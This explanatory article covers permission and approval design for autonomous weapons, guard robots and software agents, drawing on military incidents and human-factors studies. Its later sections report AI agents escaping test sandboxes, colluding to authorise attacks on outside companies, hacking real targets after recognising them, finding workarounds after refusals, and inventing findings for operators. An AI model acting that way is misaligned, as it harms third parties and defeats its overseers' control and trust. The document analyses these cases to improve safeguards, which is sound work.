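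Taken literally, this would cancel every approval, since each new camera frame differs from the last. The designer therefore has to list the facts that matter for each action. For the shock, these could be that it is the same man, that he is still holding the bar, and that a worker is still within his reach.

### Ninety seconds in the yard

The figures in this example are illustrative. The robot is standing in a doorway to block the man, and it needs 90 percent confidence to do so. Cars on the road outside keep dazzling its camera. The hold lasts ten seconds. In the first run, the robot may block again only after its confidence has stayed above 90 percent for 15 seconds, rather than the ten suggested earlier, because of the traffic. In the second run, it may block again as soon as its confidence is high enough.

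| Time | What happens | Confidence that blocking is allowed | With the recovery rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot is in the doorway | 94 percent | Block | Block |
| 20 s | Headlights dazzle the camera | 85 percent | Observe | Observe |
| 24 s | The car has passed | 92 percent | Observe | Block |
| 28 s | A second car arrives | 86 percent | Observe | Observe |
| 33 s | It has passed | 93 percent | Observe | Block |
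| 38 s | A third car arrives | 84 percent | Observe | Observe |
| 45 s | The road is clear | 93 percent | Observe | Block |
| 60 s | It has been clear for 15 seconds | 93 percent | Block | Block |
| 70 s | A second person joins the man | Unclear | Hold | Hold |
| 80 s | The guard hasn't answered | Unclear | Observe | Observe |
| 90 s | The example ends | Unclear | Observe | Observe |
| **Changes of state** | | | **4** | **8** |

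The recovery rule halves the number of changes. Without it, the robot lunges into the doorway three more times in 25 seconds, which could easily frighten the man into picking up a weapon. Each return also counts as a new block, so the four blocks use 20 points, the man's entire allowance for the night under the running total. The two blocks in the first run used 10 points.

The rule's drawback is that the doorway stays open for 40 seconds in a row, so the man can walk out. But the second run doesn't really keep him in either, because even its shortest gap lasts four seconds, long enough for a man running at five metres a second to cover 20 metres. For a trespasser, leaving the doorway open is the calmer failure and seems clearly better. A second threshold of 95 percent would have been stricter still. The robot's confidence never got that high, so it would not have blocked him again at all.

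At 70 seconds, the robot still has to ask even though the camera is working well, because the guard approved nothing concerning the second person. It moves aside and waits. If the second person walks away, the robot should not go back to blocking when the hold expires, even after 15 good seconds, because it would be acting on a request that nobody answered.

### Which permissions survive a lost link

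If the connection to the operator fails, every hold will end without an answer. The system can still keep the permissions that never depended on the link. For the drone swarm sent against ten tanks, the division might look like this:

| Permission | What it depends on | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, avoid obstacles, return to base | Onboard navigation | Continues |
| Watch and track tanks | Onboard sensors | Continues |
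| Attack one of the six tanks kept in view | An unbroken track, inside the approved area and time | Continues until one of these fails |
| Attack a tank found again after a gap | An operator's confirmation that it is the same tank | Ends |
| Attack anything else | A new authorization | Unavailable |

Real weapons already operate under something like the third row. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their connection, although operators normally flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their course without a radio signal, identify and rank targets, and explode on impact. Ranking targets within a group gives the machine more freedom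 than following one aircraft does, so permission to rank targets offline should be a separate entry.

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorized person hadn't already selected. The policy section of the 2023 replacement has no separate sentence on lost links, though the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit. A designer would do well to write the 2012 rule into the authorization anyway.

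To prevent an enemy from jamming everything and creating a sanctuary where no drone may attack, Oktenli proposes planning a minimum set of permissions that survive jamming, as in the table, and letting some kinds of target remain eligible if several independent onboard sensors agree. Oktenli rejects full authority under jamming because it "simply converts uncertainty into permission," and points out that enemies already attack links, sensors and navigation.

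This is a good answer for the six tanks, which the drones can still attack. It doesn't help with the four that dropped out of view, so the enemy still gains something from jamming. The commander can accept that loss or seek a broader authorization before launch, with all the approvals that would require. The drones shouldn't broaden the authorization themselves when they lose radio contact.

Intermittent jamming is a subtler threat than continuous jamming, and Oktenli notes that it can be cheaper and harder to locate. If one good reading restores full permission, an enemy who controls the interference can influence when the drone is allowed to fire. But if recovery requires 15 seconds without interference, a one-second pulse every 15 seconds restarts the clock each time, so a jammer that is on for only 7 percent of the time can keep permission off indefinitely. Losing permission is the safer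 failure for a drone near civilians, but it could leave a ship undefended against missiles, which is one reason Oktenli rejects a single recovery rule for all weapons. A second sensor that the jammer doesn't affect would help in both cases.

### Continuous authorization for software agents

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) takes the software engineering idea of adjusting permissions as conditions change and applies it to an agent that trades shares. A person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the system keeps recalculating how much authority the current evidence supports within that limit. The result can go up or down without anyone changing the ceiling.

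Shajari distinguishes valid evidence, which is authentic and still in date, from applicable evidence, which fits the present situation. A test showing that the guard robot recognizes people well on clear nights remains valid in fog, but it is no longer much use to the guard. Checking only the expiry date would not reveal this.

In one test, the person's ceiling allowed orders of up to $30,000, and the evidence supported live orders of up to $10,000. The market then moved into a condition in which nobody had evaluated the agent. The agent, its instructions and its credentials stayed the same, but its limit fell to $1,000 and it could only propose practice orders for a human to approve. It regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal.

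Each change in authority also gets a new number, called an epoch. An approval carries the epoch in which the system issued it, and the gateway rejects the approval if that epoch is out of date. In another test, the system approved an order under epoch 1, then its authority shrank and the epoch became 2. The gateway blocked the order before it reached the simulated broker. In a control test, changing the dashboard's color theme did not change the epoch, so the pending order stayed valid. This is a practical way to tie an approval to its evidence without canceling it for every trivial change.

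The numbers could also work for the yard robot. A shock would carry the number in force when the guard approved it, and that number would change when the man dropped the bar. Recalculating the number is unlikely to be the main delay. In Shajari's measurements, recalculation took under four millionths of a second on average, though on a different configuration from the trading one and without any network delay.

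Unlike re-confirmation, this approach lets authority return without a new human decision. That may be acceptable for a trade with a dollar limit, but it would be a poor rule for shocks. The description of the market test mentions no waiting period, so a market that kept crossing the threshold might repeatedly switch the agent's authority back and forth, though each change would cancel the orders approved before it.

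Evidence alone doesn't determine the limit either, so somebody has to choose how cautious the policy should be. With the same evidence and the same ceiling, a cautious policy cut the agent's limit to $1,000 and barred live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed $5,000 and let live trading continue.

The tests cover one trading program and a simulated broker. They don't show what happens if authority changes after the gateway's check but before an outside broker carries out the order. A robot with a shock device has the same gap between the last check and the moment current flows, so the final check belongs in the device's controller.

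### Testing the gates

The Pentagon already requires much of the necessary testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Testers must try to deceive the AI and poison its data, and they must use simulations linked to the live system to explore failures and degraded conditions. They must also support ways of returning a fielded system to a safer mode if it performs badly. A Department of Defense guidebook on earlier-stage testing (2025) adds continuous and adversarial testing to these methods.

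The manual doesn't yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Its procedures therefore wouldn't apply to a drone controlled by a language model until the department updates them. Oktenli also points out that recording the permission state over time isn't standard practice. A tester may learn that jamming fooled the target classifier but not whether the weapon was allowed to fire at that moment.

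To close that gap, testers can plot the permission throughout an attack and target the recovery rule directly. For the yard robot, they could try the following:

- **Pulses:** Dazzle the camera for one second in every five. The robot should stop blocking and stay stopped.
- **Early recovery:** Give it 14 seconds of clear pictures, then dazzle it again. It should never have resumed blocking.
- **Slow decline:** Dim the lights over half an hour, so that no single change is large. The robot should still lose the permission when its confidence falls below 90 percent.
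- **Silence:** Leave a request unanswered, or switch off the checking computer during a hold. Neither should lead to a shock.
- **A changed scene:** Approve a shock, then have the actor drop the bar or swap places with somebody else before the robot can fire.
- **A software update:** Change the model version after an approval. The old approval should no longer work.

The testers should record how long each withdrawal takes, how often a permission returns too early, and how many times per minute the state changes. They should also count the useful actions the robot failed to take, since a robot that never acts would pass most of these tests.

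Even if 300 independent trials produce no wrongful recovery, the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That bound applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, and a real attacker will look for others. Public results on such gates are still limited. For example, Oktenli (2026) has released a drone design that builds limits on authority into the control loop, along with data from 250 runs, all simulated.

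## Checking that a human confirmation is a real decision

Tests of the gates can show that the yard robot waits for the guard's answer, but not whether the guard thought before answering. A guard who presses "approve" after one second while watching another screen ends the hold without judging whether the man should get a shock.

A real decision needs enough time, relevant information, the ability to refuse, and a workload that leaves room for attention. A department can measure each of these:

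| Condition | Measure | Warning sign in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds from request to answer | A third of shock approvals take under two seconds |
| Information | Share of requests that come with evidence from another source | The guard sees only the robot's label, "armed intruder" |
| Ability to refuse | Refusal rate, and what the robot does after a refusal | The robot tries something similar by another route |
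| Workload | Requests per hour, and how many expire unanswered | Answers get faster as the shift goes on |

The average response time can look acceptable even when some answers are very quick. If five answers take one second each and five take 15 seconds, the average is eight seconds.

Refusal rates are ambiguous too. Suppose two guards each receive 500 requests, 10 of them wrong, and each refuses 10, a refusal rate of 2 percent. One guard refuses nine of the wrong requests and one good one. The other refuses at random to look careful, and stops only 0.2 wrong requests on average.

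Planted errors would reveal the difference between these guards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests putting known mistakes into an AI agent's output and treating each one a reviewer misses as direct evidence of weakened judgment. For example, the guard might get a shock request with a recording in which the man has already dropped the bar. The device must not deliver a shock in these tests, whatever the guard answers. The test needs many trials, because a guard who catches 17 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent.

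For a confirmation to be a real decision, a refusal must also prevent the refused action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent may empty the folder with a different tool. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

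### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both men aboard. The crew's radar had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply, and fired in self-defense.

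The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official British inquiry, says the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army site, says three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction. The figures are compatible because the crew's decision was only part of that period.

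The Patriot crew had very little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. They lacked the codes for one identification mode, and the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing a missile were based on weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria.

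The inquiry also blamed the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could have refused to fire, but their training discouraged it. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and the battery had successfully hit a ballistic missile the day before, which is unlikely to have made them more skeptical.

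In another Patriot shootdown, the system misclassified a US Navy aircraft, someone approved the shot, and the pilot died, according to the AI Incident Database's listing alongside The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). In both cases, the human approval added no independent check on the machine's mistake.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The plane had been in the air for about seven minutes, and the captain had only part of that time to decide whether to fire.

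This time the machine's data were mostly right. The ship's Aegis system detected the airliner's civilian identification signal soon after takeoff. But an operator had linked the plane to a military signal that came from an aircraft on the ground, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. A sailor checked the flight schedule and reported no such flight, partly because the control room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was late. The captain then heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

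The official inquiry was the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the inquiry found that the plane was climbing inside its air corridor, while the Pentagon had first said publicly that it was diving outside the corridor. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of another US ship, the USS Sides, judged the plane non-hostile seconds before the launch.

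The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a crew under severe stress. Crowe said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft hadn't come to join the fight. On this account, the captain fired because he lacked a reason to hold fire.

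Trusting the machine led to the Tornado's loss, while the Vincennes crew acted against what their own system was recording. So neither "trust the system" nor "doubt the system" would be a good rule for the guard. In both cases, the operators needed a quick way to check the label on the screen against other evidence.

### Petrov's refusal

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported incoming American missiles and rated its data as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide, and he declined to report the attack as real. It was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, so he was relying on something the computer's assessment didn't include.

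The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, uses Petrov's case, without naming him, to argue that people must be able to step back into an automated decision. But Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate because they fear their own judgment is wrong, and to hesitate more as the machines become more accurate. Petrov's case shows that a person can overrule a machine's high-confidence warning, but it doesn't show how often another officer would have done so.

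### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Researchers call overreliance on a machine's output automation bias, and the rejection of good machine advice algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries. Everyone had seven or ten seconds per trial to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

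Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 percent. Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the source of the advice had been tested extensively (8.5 percent) than when told its testing was incomplete (4.6 percent), so it may help to show an operator how well a system has done in tests.

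Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure may overstate their distrust. The cadets' 516 trials nearly match the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the count may include people who kept an answer that was already right. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and none of the cadets was tired or under fire.

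*Black Box Warfare* (2026) studies a situation closer to a real decision to attack. Its two experiments used a replica of an AI targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed this gap, and the team found no automation bias.

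This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's output. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice a wrong target, because someone can distrust AI in general and still miss a particular error. More detail may also persuade people to approve a bad strike.

Colin Holbrook at the University of California, Merced, led earlier drone-strike simulations with contrasting results. UC Merced's *Study* reports that participants trusted AI too much even though they took the task seriously and wanted to avoid killing innocent people.

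Evidence from actual wars is disputed. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, mentions reports that Israeli officers approved targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the more important decision when they chose those levels, before any officer looked at a target.

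### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents may answer dozens of requests a day, and many stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that poor user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

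In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, another saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, and a third wrote its own rules in advance.

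| Group | Requests per person | Unauthorized actions people approved when asked | Unauthorized actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked every time | 18 | 40.3 percent | 59.6 percent |
| Filtered by a model | 10 | 46.1 percent | 53.9 percent |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 66.8 percent | 39.6 percent |

The group that was asked about every action spent 142 seconds on its 18 decisions, about eight seconds each, which is how long the guard in the yard is supposed to need. It still approved two in five of the unauthorized actions. People in all three groups said they felt in control, so asking operators whether they feel in control is a poor test of whether their confirmations are real decisions.

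The people who wrote rules mostly chose "ask," which put off the decision, and then usually approved the action when asked. They may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect, because this group saw only the actions its rules sent to it, and Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. The session also took about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after hours of requests.

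*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models what happens when a human reviewer tires, and finds that a system that asks more often can be less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a site's robots take 500 actions in a shift and 10 are wrong. If they ask about all 500, a tired guard might catch 30 percent of the errors, or three. If they ask only about the 50 riskiest actions, which include eight of the errors, an alert guard who catches 80 percent would stop about six. Asking less often helps only if the robots rank risk well, since nobody reviews the other 450 actions.

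### The case for deciding earlier

In the Lieber Institute article on map cells, Michael Carey says approving a machine's targets in seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature." Carey points to a British minister who insisted both that a human must be in the loop and that it must be possible to take the human out when required. On this view, people should decide earlier, when they have time to think about where and how a weapon may act.

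CNA (2018), a research center that works for the US Navy, reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan, even though a person made the final decision each time. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009, the international force did some of the work before the final decision, for instance by studying normal civilian activity in an area. CNA's analysis suggests that this reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to missions.

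The final approver also sees only what remains after earlier filtering. Schraagen writes in *Bounded Autonomy* that choosing targets can involve hundreds of people over months. According to War on the Rocks (2026), AI can narrow the options long before a commander knows a choice has been made.

But automation also reaches the steps before the final decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a US admiral's promise that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI turns hours or days of work into seconds. It also reports that an Army corps using AI did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If software replaces most of those people, fewer are left to catch an error before the final approval.

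The number of targets then becomes a problem. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Reviewing 50 targets at ten minutes each would take one officer more than eight hours every day.

### The case for a person at the moment of force

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that a human should make the final decision, even though Ramos once got it wrong. In August 2009, the platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the gunners to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two fellow Rangers.

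A machine might have made the same mistake with the same information. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that AI could have helped by flagging contradictions between the sources, and that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude. But a child crouching in a street could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks a human has to judge intent and context to tell which.

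CNA's cases show that people often misread such scenes too. The stronger argument for having a person decide at the end is that they may notice a fact nobody planned for, as Petrov did. A machine acting on an earlier authorization can respond to such a fact only if it can recognize it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Defenses against incoming projectiles would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when necessary. The group cites studies finding that drivers who take back control from automated cars need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal awareness of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven.

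Those studies provide little evidence about how long it takes to recognize a surrender or a friendly aircraft. The proposal also cites the Tornado shootdown and gives the operator's decision time as less than ten seconds, but the Ministry of Defence puts it at about a minute. By the ministry's figure, the crew had about 12 times the proposed five-second minimum and still fired at a friendly aircraft. A five-second delay would stop only the most careless approvals, but it is still worth requiring where waiting endangers nobody. In the yard, the "approve" button could stay inactive for five seconds while "refuse" and "stop" work immediately.

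A weapon or robot may need both an early and a late human decision. The early decision limits what the machine may do, and the late one is worth requiring when the person can see or find information the machine lacks. If nobody has time to do that, the machine should do only what the early authorization clearly covers, and a button press shouldn't be recorded as a separate human decision.

### Designing requests people will check

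The robot should ask the guard to decide only about shocks and newly arrived people, and should handle minor doubts by backing off. In Yan's results, however, the groups that received fewer requests did not refuse more of the bad ones, so a department should test any reduction in requests with planted errors. In each remaining request, the robot should tell the guard whether anyone can undo the action.

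Next to "armed man near worker," the guard's screen could show reasons against confirming, such as "he is moving away" or "the camera lost sight of the bar for two seconds." On the Vincennes, the equivalent would have been "climbing" and "civilian signal." The screen should show only real contradictions, since guards would soon ignore warnings that appeared on every request. It should also offer the view from a second camera.

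An irreversible step can require a second approver. If two people each catch 80 percent of errors independently, they both miss only 4 percent. But if the second person sees the first approval and half the time simply agrees with it, the pair misses 12 percent. The two should answer separately, and neither should benefit from an approval. A second approver suits a planned strike better than a shock during a ten-second hold, where waiting for two answers would make more requests expire.

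**Limits on systems per operator.** Suppose each robot in an active encounter sends 15 requests an hour at random times, and the guard needs eight seconds for each. Four robots would keep the guard busy for only eight minutes an hour, and ten robots for 20 minutes, but a request that arrives in the first six seconds of another review would expire before the guard could finish with it. That would happen to about 7 percent of requests with four robots and nearly 20 percent with ten. The real figures would be higher, because several robots may react to the same intruder at once.

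The department should limit how many robots each guard supervises based on how many planted errors guards catch late in a shift, and rotate guards to other work before that number falls. If guards keep missing planted errors even with one robot each, their approval isn't protecting anyone, and the robot shouldn't have a shock device.

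## Applying the limits to software agents and cyber operations

A software agent can do serious harm without using physical force. An agent that tidies a shared folder might delete the only copy of a contract, and one that defends a hospital's network might switch off a server the wards depend on. The permission table for a software agent therefore has to rank actions by something other than force.

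### Escalation without physical force

Four kinds of step matter most:

| Step | Milder action | More serious action |
|---|---|---|
| From reading to changing | Read a firewall rule | Rewrite it |
| From one's own systems to another's | Block traffic at the edge of one's own network | Log in to the machine that sent it |
| From reversible to irreversible | Draft an email | Send it |
| From one agent to many | One agent queries a server | Fifty copies query it at once |

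Reading data can cause harm that can't be undone. If an agent sends patient records to the wrong person, the originals stay intact, but nobody can make that person forget what they read. Reading confidential data therefore needs its own row in the table.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or making a trade, than on reversible ones. However, undoing a step does not always undo its effects. A technician can restart a server in ten minutes, but a patient may have missed a dose by then.

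The harm also depends on what the agent acts on, since the same command may disconnect a receptionist's laptop or a ventilator. In the Modern War Institute article on pausing before high-stakes actions, Oktenli proposes that an agent's authority to take an action should depend on how critical the target is.

The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook because each copy can behave correctly on its own. If the fifty copies each send 20 requests a second, the server gets 1,000 a second and may fail.

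### Which rules cover automated cyber defense

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Its stop-or-ask rule for weapons therefore doesn't apply to a program that defends a network.

Other military rules do apply. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the US military authorizes offensive cyber operations in the same way as physical ones, and it conducts defensive operations inside and outside its own network. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018) sets out the doctrine for planning and carrying out both kinds of operation. Because defensive operations can extend beyond the defended network, an order to a military agent should state whether the agent may leave the network it defends.

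Private defenders face stricter limits. According to Lawfare, a company may lawfully monitor its own network and block malicious traffic there, but "hacking back" typically means acting on someone else's network. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bars access without authorization. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House's New Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Seek to Deter Adversaries* adds that hacking back has long been controversial because of its potential for collateral damage.

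Some defensive tools are harder to classify. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin puts beacons that signal the location of stolen data in a "grayer area." A beacon that causes damage looks more like hacking back. An agent shouldn't have to make that distinction during an attack, so a lawyer should decide before handover whether the agent may use beacons.

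The legal limit may also change. On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on letting vetted private companies hack foreign criminal networks under government control. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* reports that the central legal question remains unsettled, and Cooley finds it unclear whether a participating company could still face private lawsuits. Until now, the law has generally barred companies from such operations without court authorization, according to SecureWorld's *Trump Memo Lets Private Firms Hack Back at Cybercriminals*. An ordinary company should therefore treat the edge of its own network as a hard limit for its agents.

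### The attackers' own approval points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers tricked the company's AI model into treating their attack as a defensive exercise but kept some decisions for themselves. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

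The model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, according to Anthropic. They approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen logins to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one of the company's examples, one to four hours of work by the model required two to ten minutes of human attention.

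Each of these approvals came at an escalation. The attackers gave the model wide freedom between approvals but little authority to escalate. This suggests that a few well-placed confirmations need not slow an agent much, which weakens the argument that defenders don't have time to ask. Re-confirmation can keep an agent within its operator's wishes, but it didn't protect the victims here because the operators wanted the break-ins.

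The people approving these steps also had unreliable information, because the model overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting logins that didn't work. A defender reviewing an agent's report has the same problem and should see the underlying logs as well as the summary. Anthropic's account is also limited because the company could see only how the group used Anthropic's model.

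### Agents that left their test environments

People had ordered the intrusions in the 2025 campaign, but in the summer of 2026, agents broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes security tests in which agents had to solve difficult tasks in an isolated environment. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A main reason was to find answers to the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent's permission table should therefore include a row for giving up and reporting that it can't do the task.

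The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. One recognized that it shouldn't attack an outside company, and paused. Another then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization. The first agent was right to pause, but the other agent was a peer with no authority to approve the attack. Some other agents refused to take part.

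OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but because of a setup error they did. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

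The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. The second suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. The newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real, though it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

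In one of these cases, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. Meta had a similar mix-up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A name is evidently a poor boundary, and a list of permitted machines that the network enforces would be better. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given models internet access without telling them to avoid using it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute didn't know at what point the agent involved had understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5.

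These incidents don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The companies had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, and experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) points out that the incidents also differed in severity. OpenAI's agents broke through controls, while Anthropic's models used a connection somebody had left open.

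Anthropic thinks that clear instructions about scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. That is plausible for a model that is mistaken about where it is, but less convincing for the OpenAI agents, some of which recognized that they were probably exceeding their task and continued. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software from its public product. That is a large improvement, but a hundredfold reduction from one run in 100 would still leave about 100 attempts in a million runs. Written limits help, but network controls are still needed to block connections that are out of scope.

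For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents can keep working during that half hour, and at one action a second, a single agent could take 1,800 more actions. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would be a safer default, though it would lose some computing time. OpenAI says it is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases.

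*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing.

### Writing permission that agents can pass on

Agents often get their permissions through OAuth, a standard in which a user issues a token, a kind of digital pass that lists what a program may do and for how long. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that a token's contents stay fixed even if the situation changes. OAuth is also a poor fit for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Ibrahim and Li propose treating delegation as a contract whose terms the system checks whenever an agent asks to do something. Those terms can include:

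- **Scope:** the agent may edit proposals but not budgets.
- **Conditions:** it may read an employee's email only from inside the company's network.
- **Expiry:** the permission ends after a set time, which can be as short as ten seconds.
- **Passing on:** each further delegation must narrow the scope.

For a chain of two agents, the rule for passing on authority can be written as:

second agent's authority = what the person may do ∩ first agent's scope ∩ second agent's scope

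The symbol ∩ means "only what both sides include." Expiry should work the same way, so if the first agent's permission ends at 14:30, it can't give the second agent permission that lasts until 14:50. Each agent also needs its own identity, so that the log doesn't record its actions as the user's. Under these rules, the "GO" message would have had no effect, because the agent that sent it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and so had none to pass on.

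Ibrahim and Li support the design with proofs that it preserves existing access rules and authorizes agents correctly, and with benchmarks of the delay it adds on large artificial sets of rules. These test how correctly and quickly the software applies the limits, but not whether the limits are sensible.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, adds that an agent's authority should shrink as its evidence gets weaker, much as the share-trading agent's limit fell in an unfamiliar market. People must write this policy in advance, and the agent may not change it. Every chain of delegation should lead back to a human, with a record of the authority granted at each step. Dykstra also suggests a test in which an auditor cuts off a data source or changes a tool's permissions, then times how long the system takes to detect that its assumptions no longer hold. These are design proposals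 rather than experimental findings.

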